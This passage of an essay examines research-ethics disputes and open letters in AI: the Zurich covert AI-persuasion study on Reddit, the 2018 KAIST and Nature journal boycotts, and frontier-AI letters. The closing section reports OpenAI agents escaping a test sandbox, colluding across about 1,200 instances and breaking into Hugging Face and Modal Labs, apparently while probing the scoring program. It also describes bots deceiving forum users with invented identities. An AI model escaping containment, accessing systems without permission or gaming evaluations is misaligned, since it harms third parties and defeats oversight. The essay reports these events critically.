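The human figure is an average that includes hasty comments, so beating it is not very impressive by itself. The researchers also compared their results with those of individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The personalised replies did better than 98% of the experts in that group, defined as users who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

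Profiling people, the most intrusive part of the experiment, seems to have gained the researchers almost nothing. The personalised replies beat the generic ones by 1.2 percentage points, far less than the uncertainty in either figure.

The figures are also hard to interpret. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers excluded posts that had since disappeared from the forum, which left 478. If stubborn posters were more likely to delete their posts, this would have inflated the success rate, and the researchers did not say whether they had treated the human baseline the same way. They also did not separate the effect of the arguments from that of the invented experiences. A user who awarded a delta to a supposed abuse survivor may have found the story more convincing than the reasoning, and people who lied as freely might also have done better than 2.7%. A delta also records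 only what a user conceded in a conversation, not whether they still held the new view a week later.

The researchers wrote that no user had raised concerns that the comments might be AI-generated, and took this as a hint that networks of bots could blend into online communities. The forum's members may not have noticed the bots, but the researchers left out that Reddit had banned 21 accounts, most of those in the experiment, early on.

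### What the ethics committee had advised

The ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the study in April 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). It was one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. The committee considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

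The researchers could not follow the forum's rules and post undisclosed AI comments there. A committee with the power to refuse could have made them redesign or drop the study, but the Zurich committee only makes recommendations, which the university says are not legally binding. The researchers went ahead, and later told Reddit users that the committee had approved their approach and had acknowledged that prior consent was impractical.

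The researchers also changed the study after the review. The committee had authorised arguments based on values, but the moderators said the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it again. The researchers had told the moderators that the university accepted applications for a group of studies before the details of each were settled. The approval therefore seems to have covered a vaguer and milder study than the one they ran.

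Wiley kept the Dalian face paper because a university had approved the research. The Zurich researchers could not rely on their approval in the same way after their university revealed what its committee had advised. If they had still tried to publish, a journal editor following COPE's guidance could have treated the experiment as unethical research.

### From a private complaint to a public one

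The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after they had finished posting. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so. The moderators asked them not to publish and complained to the university. They wanted the university to do what it could to prevent publication, review how the study had been approved and apologise publicly. They also wanted stricter oversight of AI experiments on people and a rule requiring researchers to get moderators' explicit permission before experimenting on a forum's users.

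The private complaint achieved little. The chair of the ethics committee replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning and that the committee would be stricter in future. The committee had no legal power to stop publication, and the university opposed stopping it, calling the risks "minimal" and the insights too important to suppress. The researchers also refused to abandon the paper. The discussions lasted more than a month, according to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025).

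On Saturday 26 April the moderators published a statement that included the university's reply and a list of the 13 accounts. Other researchers quickly criticised the study on social media. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), published on 28 April, quoted Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". That evening Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced that the company had banned all the accounts and was preparing "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers. On 29 April the university said that the researchers had decided not to publish.

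The moderators changed the outcome by going public. They had been making the same request in private for a month, and the researchers gave way within three days of the public post. The effect of the legal threat is harder to judge. It came only a day before the university's announcement, and a lawsuit could have harmed the researchers far more than bad press. The university said the researchers had decided "on their own accord". In a message shown to The Atlantic, one of them wrote of receiving dozens of death threats, so fear may also have influenced them.

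The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) was the nearest thing to a collective censure by the profession, but it probably came too late to matter. It refers to Reddit's response, so it cannot have appeared before the evening of 28 April. The coalition's members called the experiment unethical. They asked ethics boards, editors and peer reviewers to be more vigilant, and regulators and companies to support transparency about experiments on the public. They did not ask anybody to block the paper. They worried, among other things, that companies would use such scandals as an excuse to restrict independent research.

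The university later told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, and that the researchers alone were therefore responsible (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). This is hard to reconcile with the formal warning, which a university spokesperson had confirmed on 29 April. The lead researcher and the principal investigator may be different people, but the university has refused to name anyone.

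### Whether the question justified the deception

The researchers wrote in a reply, quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, that the study's benefits "substantially outweigh its risks". They argued that people behave differently when they know somebody is trying to persuade them, and that malicious users of AI will not ask for consent. Most earlier experiments had taken place in artificial settings, often with paid participants. Research ethics leaves room for this argument. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that high social value can justify deception, although she stressed that informed consent is a cornerstone of ethical research.

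The moderators replied that OpenAI had recently used a downloaded copy of the forum to test how persuasive its models were, without experimenting on people who had not consented. This method could not fully replace the experiment, because a downloaded discussion cannot show how the original poster would have responded to a new argument.

A bigger weakness in the researchers' argument is that they could have kept the forum's members unaware of the experiment without also keeping it from the moderators. They could have asked the moderators in confidence, and the members would have behaved no differently. An interviewee in Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, accepted that researchers may sometimes do without individual consent if the risk is low, no other method would work and they explain themselves afterwards, but said that research in a community needs the consent of whoever has authority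 over that community. The moderators say they would have refused, in which case the researchers could have looked for another forum. The researchers also never explained why the experiment needed an account that posed as a rape victim.

Later research makes the deception look even less necessary. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with laypeople, professional canvassers and world championship debaters in nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, and almost three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real charity donations. Its advantage seemed to come from producing more information faster, since coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. The Zurich researchers could not offer such an explanation for their own result.

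In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots, one of which secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Because Kalla knew their views beforehand, participants presumably knew they were in a study, but not what the chatbot was doing. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

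Those results also suggest a more modest reading of the Zurich figures. People on r/changemyview had asked for counterarguments, so the attempt to persuade them was open and only the persuader's identity was hidden. A high rate of deltas does not show that bots could sway people who had not asked for a debate. However, Kalla's participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, so he did not test the effect of AI posing as a person.

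It would be unfair to judge a 2024 decision by experiments from 2026, but the Zurich researchers themselves cited several earlier studies in which language models had matched or beaten human persuaders. They were testing a known result in a more realistic setting, which is useful but a weaker reason to deceive people than investigating an entirely open question.

The university thought the experiment's risks were minimal, while Fiesler saw evidence of harm in the reactions of the forum's members. Logan MacGregor, a moderator who had valued the forum as "a safe human place", told Ho that he felt violated. Much of this distress came from learning about the experiment, but the researchers had always planned to disclose it, so they should have expected such reactions. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they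 were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they did not.

### Reviews, rules and the surviving draft

The researchers eventually issued a "full and deeply felt apology". They also said they had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

The ethics committee said it would coordinate with online communities before such experiments, which is less than the explicit permission the moderators had asked for. The university also promised to investigate the incident and its own review process, but no findings seem to be public. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of users but had not opened a formal investigation when she spoke to Swissinfo. Reddit, whose rules already prohibited deceptive impersonation, promised to get better at detecting fake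 accounts.

Ethics approval did not settle another dispute over Reddit research either. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* reports that Minna Lyons of Liverpool John Moores University and her co-authors said they had approval for a study but chose to retract it after extensive complaints, including from people with personal experience of its subject.

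The researchers had closed public access to the Zurich draft by 30 April 2025, but it is still available through a copy that Retraction Watch downloaded and linked to. The Atlantic also reported the draft's main finding, while regretting that nobody would probably ever be able to assess its accuracy. The study went unpublished, as the moderators had wanted in order to deter other researchers. But its persuasion rates still circulate without the peer review or data that readers would need to check them.

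## The 2018 boycotts of KAIST and Nature Machine Intelligence

In the spring of 2018, two groups of AI researchers pledged to withhold their own work. People who signed the letter to Springer or the statement about GPT-4chan made no such commitment. Fewer than sixty researchers threatened to stop collaborating with KAIST, a South Korean university, over a military research centre, and its president publicly gave the assurance they wanted within about a day. The new journal Nature Machine Intelligence launched even though about three thousand people had pledged to have nothing to do with it.

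### The centre and the threat

KAIST, formerly the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, is a state-run research university. On 20 February 2018 it opened the Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence with Hanwha Systems, a South Korean arms company. New Atlas' *South Korea establishes research center to develop autonomous weapons* lists the center's four initial research areas: command and decision systems, navigation for very large unmanned undersea vehicles, aircraft training systems, and object tracking and recognition. Jun's (2018) *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons* reports that twenty-five KAIST researchers would take part and that Hanwha hoped to finish the work by the end of the year.

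Jun's article in The Korea Times set off the protest. It described the partners as "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms" and explained that AI arms "would search for and eliminate targets without human control". This explanation defined such weapons in general and did not describe the four projects, but the organisers of the boycott later applied it to KAIST's centre in a press release. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reproduces the release. The list of projects gave the organisers better grounds for concern, since a weapon that chooses its own targets needs software to recognise and track objects.

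Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, had been campaigning against autonomous weapons since at least 2015, when he helped release an open letter calling for a ban. He and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups, each wrote privately to KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin. As far as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, knew, neither received a reply. Russell told Hsu, in *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*, that Walsh waited two weeks before proposing a boycott and asking other researchers to sign.

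The organisers released the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018) on 4 April. Its 56 signatories came from 30 countries and included Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Jürgen Schmidhuber. They declared that they would "boycott all collaborations with any part of KAIST" until Shin gave assurances that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". They would not, for example, visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to any research project involving it.

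The researchers boycotting KAIST did not demand that it close the centre or break with Hanwha, although they disliked the company's record. Norway had excluded Hanwha from its state pension fund because of the group's involvement in cluster munitions. A spokesman for Hanwha Systems replied that the group's holding company made the munitions, according to *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* (Park, 2018).

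Ronald Arkin, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought it "a bit extreme" to boycott an entire university over one laboratory (quoted in Crowder 2018, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). The objection is fair, since KAIST had 60 professors working in AI, many of whom presumably had nothing to do with Hanwha. Russell also had misgivings about boycotts in general, but he considered this one appropriate because AI researchers had already shown broad public agreement against such weapons, so KAIST could hardly claim that the signatories had made up a rule for this case.

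### Shin's reply

KAIST responded within hours, possibly before the letter was public, because Times Higher Education had asked it for comment. In the magazine's article, *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* (2018), Shin said he was "saddened" by the threat and denied any intention of working on lethal autonomous weapons. He promised KAIST would not conduct research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He also wrote to the signatories and issued an official statement on 5 April.

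Walsh saw "two significant concessions" in the reply, according to the Taipei Times (2018): KAIST would not develop autonomous weapons, and it would ensure meaningful human control. He consulted the other signatories, and they called off the boycott on 9 April, five days after announcing it. Walsh had hoped the boycott would add urgency to a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons, which opened in Geneva the same day.

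Going public made a difference. Walsh said in TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no* that he had first sought assurances privately more than a month earlier. The moderators of r/changemyview had a similar experience with the University of Zurich. But it is hard to tell whether Shin was more worried about losing collaborators or about headlines linking his university with killer robots. He replied too quickly for the boycott itself to have harmed KAIST.

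### What the assurance left unchanged

KAIST announced on 5 April that it would continue working with Hanwha and researching defence technology, and the centre stayed open. The signatories had not asked for inspections, and neither side announced any. "Short of repudiating the contract itself, this was the best we could hope for," Russell told Hsu, adding that many signatories wanted to monitor KAIST's work.

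Shin also did not define meaningful human control. Walsh pointed out that human control would be difficult with the unmanned submarine, which might be unable to communicate while under water. Having a person approve its mission in advance is a very different kind of control from having them approve each attack.

KAIST was not especially open about the centre either. It removed the news of the opening from its website and, as Park noted, called Hanwha Systems an "IT firm" in a press release. Shin described the centre's aims to Times Higher Education as logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training. He did not mention object tracking, although the university included it in the list that the Taipei Times reported that week.

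If Shin was telling the truth, KAIST had never planned to build such weapons, so the boycott did not change its plans. If he was not, outsiders could not find out whether the plans had changed. *Conflicted intelligence* (Beck, Beenes and Kayser 2020), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, treats the episode as proof that scientists can play an important part in preventing the development of lethal autonomous weapons, which is more than the evidence supports. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) says more cautiously that KAIST "soon clarified" that it would not work on them. The public promise still has some value, because KAIST's staff and students can quote it if somebody proposes such a project, and building the weapons would be more embarrassing after promising not to.

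By June, KAIST had also set up an ethics subcommittee on AI and invited Walsh to speak at a workshop, according to *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI* (Jun, 2018). He was among the invited speakers at the resulting public forum on 21 June, which is described in *KAIST workshop on Taiming AI engineering ethics and policy* (UnBias, 2018). Walsh had organised the boycott, so his invitation suggests that relations had recovered quickly.

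Little seems to be public about what the centre produced, but KAIST and the Hanwha group have kept working together. In August 2020 Hanwha Systems signed a three-year agreement with KAIST's graduate school of AI on joint research and training (Lee, *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*). Hanwha Systems also joined an AI and electronic warfare research centre that Korea Aerospace Industries set up at its facility within KAIST (Chen, *KAI Sets Up Artificial Intelligence-Electronic Warfare Research Center*). In July 2025 KAIST was one of more than ten partners in another Hanwha Systems agreement, on defence AI that South Korea could run independently (The Asia Business Daily, *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development*).

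The project closest to the signatories' concerns is the Autonomy Hub, which Hanwha Aerospace opened at KAIST in July 2023. Kim (2023), in *Hanwha Aerospace, KAIST to jointly develop off-road self-driving techs*, says the project aims to get unmanned military vehicles to their destinations across rough ground without prior information about the route. The researchers also worked on ways for a vehicle to estimate its location when an enemy jams radio signals. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology* gave the first half of 2026 as the end date.

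None of these reports describes a machine that decides for itself whom to attack, so they do not show that KAIST broke its promise. But operators may be unable to contact a vehicle while it drives itself through jamming, which is the problem Walsh had raised about the submarine. If such a vehicle were armed, it would raise the question of whether Shin's assurance ruled it out.

### Three thousand pledges against a journal

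On 28 April 2018, less than three weeks after the KAIST boycott ended, Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, released a petition against *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Springer Nature planned to launch the journal in January 2019 and charge for access to it, while almost all the main outlets in machine learning charged neither readers nor authors. In an earlier dispute over access charges, the editorial board of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned together in 2001 and founded a free one, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

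The signatories pledged not to submit papers to the new journal, review for it or edit it. Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018) quotes them as calling its adoption as an outlet of record for machine learning "a retrograde step". They also rejected journals that are free to read but charge authors, and said they would welcome new ones that charged nobody. Dietterich said he wanted "to lower the barriers to research progress" for scientists with little money.

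More than 2,000 people had signed by 30 April, according to The Register's *AI boffins rebel against closed-access academic journal* (2018). *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (Price, 2018) cites a count from Science of about 3,000 by 15 May.

The journal replied on Twitter the day after the petition appeared. It said it respected the signatories' position but thought it could "co-exist" with free outlets by connecting different fields and publishing interdisciplinary work (The Next Web's *Here's why thousands of AI researchers will boycott a science journal* (2018)). The journal launched in January 2019 as planned and has since become one of the most cited in AI.

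The boycott failed to stop Nature Machine Intelligence or deprive it of good papers. The signatories' larger fear has not come true, since machine learning researchers still publish mainly at conferences such as NeurIPS, whose papers are free to read. But these conferences already dominated the field in 2018 and would probably have continued to without a petition.

### Why the smaller boycott won a concession

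Belfield, borrowing from labour economics, defines bargaining power as the ability to impose losses on the other side if it refuses to agree, and to avoid or absorb one's own. By this definition, a boycott with 56 signatories can be stronger than one with 3,000 if the target needs those 56 people and can easily satisfy them.

To satisfy the KAIST boycotters, Shin only had to promise not to do something he said KAIST had never intended to do, and he kept the centre, the contract and the partnership. Springer Nature would have had to give up subscription income without charging authors to replace it. At about this time, it was telling investors that it used its brands to charge academics "premium" prices, according to Times Higher Education's *Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field* (2018). The difference in what they had to give up might by itself explain both outcomes.

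The journal also depended much less on the people boycotting it. Belfield cites estimates of the world's AI talent ranging from 22,400 to 300,000 people. Three thousand signatories would be about 13% of the smallest estimate and 1% of the largest, so most possible authors and reviewers had not signed. The journal could also recruit biologists, physicists and engineers who used machine learning but had no attachment to the field's free conferences. KAIST could have found other collaborators too, but not many of Hinton's or Bengio's standing. The KAIST boycott also covered the whole university, which Arkin found excessive. That breadth probably gave the threat much of its force, because even professors unconnected with Hanwha had a reason to press Shin for an answer.

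The signatories of the KAIST letter also made their pledge conditional, stating what Shin had to promise and what they would do until he did. Dietterich's petition included no such condition. An editor could infer that the signatories would accept a journal free to both readers and authors, but they had not offered to end their boycott if *Nature Machine Intelligence* became one.

The signatories had pledged to boycott KAIST only until Shin gave the required assurance, so they could hardly continue once he had, and they gave up their leverage before seeing any evidence of what the centre was doing. They could have asked KAIST to publish a list of the centre's projects or let an outside committee review them each year. Either would have made the promise easier to check, but Shin might have refused.

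A boycott also depends on signatories keeping their word. Machine learning researchers already had good free outlets, so they gave up little by avoiding Nature Machine Intelligence, and the publisher lost little because many of them might never have submitted to it. Those who did want to publish there were more tempted as its reputation rose, because a paper in a Nature journal can help a career. Signatories who reviewed for it would also have been hard to catch, since reviewers are usually anonymous. A visit to KAIST would have been harder to hide, but that boycott lasted only five days, so nobody knows how many of its 56 signatories would have kept it up for years.

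KAIST also faced a more damaging accusation, since a link to autonomous weapons threatens a university's reputation more than charging for subscriptions threatens a publisher's. These explanations all predict the same outcome, so two cases cannot show which mattered most.

The KAIST boycott is also rare because the signatories were trying to influence a research programme rather than a finished result. By the time people protested about the Harrisburg software, GPT-4chan or the Zurich experiment, the researchers had already done the work. KAIST's centre had been open for six weeks, and a promise from its president could still affect what its researchers built. This timing also makes the boycott's success hard to measure, because a project that KAIST quietly dropped, or never planned, would leave nothing for outsiders to find, whereas a retraction leaves a public notice. The signatories asked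 for a promise only from the university. Hanwha made none, and it could still develop autonomous weapons with its own engineers or another partner.

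## Letters about frontier AI systems, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 the best-known open letters in AI have concerned frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Most signatories have asked companies or governments for a pause, a prohibition or better safeguards, without condemning any particular model. British parliamentarians came closest to condemning one in August 2025, when they accused Google of breaking a public promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report.

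### The six-month pause

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, called on "all AI labs" to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, drew it up about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write safety protocols that made new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

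More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, according to Fortune (2023), and the total later reached 31,810. Early signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Connor Leahy, who had decided in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2 and now ran the AI company Conjecture. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the KAIST letter and the GPT-4chan statement, also signed. The organisers did not check names at first, and had to remove that of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had never signed.

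The signatories used GPT-4 as a yardstick, though a poor one, and did not condemn it or ask OpenAI to withdraw it. Within days, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) described the proposal as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", but a smaller model can be more powerful if its developer trains it better. OpenAI had also not published GPT-4's size, so a competitor could not have told whether its next model was too large.

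A pause would also have hurt OpenAI more than its competitors, because OpenAI was ahead and the others could have spent the six months catching up to GPT-4 without breaking the terms. Supporters could reply that a joint pause was easier to enforce then than it would be later, because very few companies could train such models.

Researchers disagreed about whether the letter addressed the right problem. Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist who co-wrote the first paper the letter cites, objected that nobody had built a "digital mind" and that her paper concerned other harms, such as concentrated power and damage to the supply of reliable information. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* also quotes the philosopher Émile Torres, who complained that the signatories ignored harm already done. Torres cited the Kenyan contractors who had reviewed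 graphic material for OpenAI at poverty-level wages. The people who condemned GPT-4chan had not needed to agree on which risks of AI matter most, because they were objecting to a single act.

No major developer paused, and in July Musk launched a competitor, xAI. This did not formally contradict the letter, because he had called for everyone to pause and had not pledged to stop if others continued.

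### Google's late safety report

On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to the chief executive of Google DeepMind. It lists 63 signatories from the British Parliament and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, including two bishops and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary. PauseAI's volunteers had emailed their representatives to ask them to sign. The signatories named a company, an act and the rule they thought it had broken, but this was not a collective censure in the strict sense, because politicians are not a professional community in machine learning.

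Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. No government enforces them. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* relies on two of the commitments. The first commits a company to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". The eighth commits it to explain "how, if at all" outside bodies such as governments take part in the assessment.

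PauseAI's timeline, TIME's reporting, and *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) show how slowly the information came out.

| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model, with no safety report |
| 3 April | Said it had tested the model but had published no report because the release was experimental |
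| 16 April | Published a short model card, a document on how a developer built and tested a model, with no mention of external testing |
| 28 April | Published a 17-page update that mentioned external testers but did not name them |
| Late June | Published a longer technical report |

Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April, long before the parliamentarians wrote their letter, that Google appeared to have broken its promises. Google did not answer when the magazine asked whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had examined Gemini.

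The signatories demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for the safety reports on all its future models, and name the government agencies and independent groups that test each model, with the dates of their tests.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. It told TIME that it had shared the model with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but admitted that the institute had received it only after the release on 25 March. Google had avoided this question in April. PauseAI had given TIME the letter before publication, which gave the reporter a reason to ask again, so the letter probably contributed to the answer. For this one model, Google had met part of the third demand.

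Whether Google broke the commitments depends partly on how one reads them. The eighth sets no deadline, and the phrase "as appropriate" in the first gives a company wide discretion. PauseAI alleged that Google had broken only the spirit of the first. Its case on the eighth is stronger, because a company that promises to explain who tests its models and then avoids a direct question about it for months has not kept the promise in any useful sense. The admission about the institute also strengthens the complaint about the first, since a government test that starts after the release cannot inform the decision to release.

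Other companies had done no better. xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July, and OpenAI had published the report on its Deep Research tool 22 days after launch. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that his group had focused on Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London. This was sensible because a British company has more reason to care about British politicians, but the letter made Google look like an exception.

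Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November on its new flagship model, describes tests by independent specialists in areas such as chemical and biological risks. The Stack linked to the report on launch day. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) was disappointed that Google had not named the specialists. In December Google DeepMind (2025) announced a closer partnership with the AI Security Institute and listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the groups that had tested Gemini 3.

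This is close to what the parliamentarians had asked for, but others had asked too. PauseAI had protested outside the company's London office, as it recounts in *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), and reporters had been criticising Google since April. Google may not have changed its policy at all. It had said in April that it would publish a model card once a model left the experimental stage, and it launched Gemini 3 as a finished product.

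### A call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute used a shorter text for its next large campaign, launched on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

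The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, the actor Stephen Fry, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, reported more than 50,000 signatures in its newsletter, and the Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015. The range of signatories helps to show politicians that the issue crosses party lines. However, most of them have no special knowledge of AI, so the statement is not a judgement by experts.

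The organisers released a poll of Americans at the same time. According to Hardin's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (2026), 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because people who dislike the lack of regulation, or have no opinion, may still want their country to build it first. The 64% figure is a more direct measure of opposition, and is already a clear majority.

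Unlike the pause letter, the statement has no time limit and is not tied to a particular model. The signatories did not say which body should impose the prohibition or how to measure scientific consensus. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only required adequate safety measures. Others may have signed because they wanted a ban. No government had enacted such a prohibition by October 2026.

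### A letter against restrictions

In June 2026, 42 security professionals published a letter at freefable.org opposing US government restrictions on Fable and Mythos, two Anthropic models. Oakden-Rayner and other critics of GPT-4chan, by contrast, had wanted a gatekeeper to limit access to that model.

People who defend computer systems have good reason to want the most capable tools. In July, for example, Hugging Face tried to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic to analyse an attack on its systems. The models' safeguards blocked the work, according to the Australian Computer Society (ACS), so the company used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that anyone can download. But an attacker could use it too, and the people who most need protection from a model's abilities may never see the letter.

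9to5Mac reported that Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so the restrictions had not ended the Fable line. The release is not evidence that the letter worked, because it came at least two months later and a government may relax restrictions when a developer has added safeguards or competitors offer something similar.

### Employees ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to pace such development deliberately.

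The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of that day's list on the code-sharing site GitHub, lists 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Anthropic employed 533 of the total, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, so about three-quarters came from Anthropic and OpenAI. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the count had risen to 1,324 by 2 August.

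Nearly a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names, perhaps because they feared a reaction from their employers or the public. But senior leaders also signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both made supportive statements, according to Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown in AI development* (2026). Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

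The title of Gold's article, like some other coverage, overstates the request. The signatories asked for the means to slow down later. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder pointed out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities outstrip control*. Mowshowitz argued in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that this distinction was one reason so many people signed. Somebody who thought it was too early to slow down could still want the option. The letter was also easy for companies to endorse because it did not require them to change anything.

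The signatories explained that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers would both prefer a joint slowdown to a race. Each still does better by continuing, because it can take the other's customers if the other slows down and would lose by slowing down if the other continues. They therefore end up in the race neither wanted. A way to check and enforce a joint slowdown would change these incentives.

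A letter cannot enforce anything, but each side can learn from it what the others would accept. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. He meant that people at rival companies would know that the others shared their concern, and know that the others knew it too. He also wanted companies to start designing mechanisms for coordination without waiting for the government. Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence, warned that an international scheme would have to be done well because "a bad implementation can make things worse", as quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk' before Altman's White House meet*.

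The employees did not threaten to withhold their work, although their employers depended on them far more than KAIST had depended on its 56 boycotters. One signatory, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic on his own in September and warned that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported.

In another letter that year, "We Will Not Be Divided", nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on how it could use their models, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI*. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. The letter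 concerned a particular contract, and the people it addressed could refuse to sign that contract.

### The attack on Hugging Face and the pauses that followed

The employees published *Pacing the Frontier* about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI progress*, the models were taking a cybersecurity test in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got out through a flaw that the software's makers did not know about, then used stolen or discovered credentials to target the companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs.

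OpenAI dated the attack to 11–13 July in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

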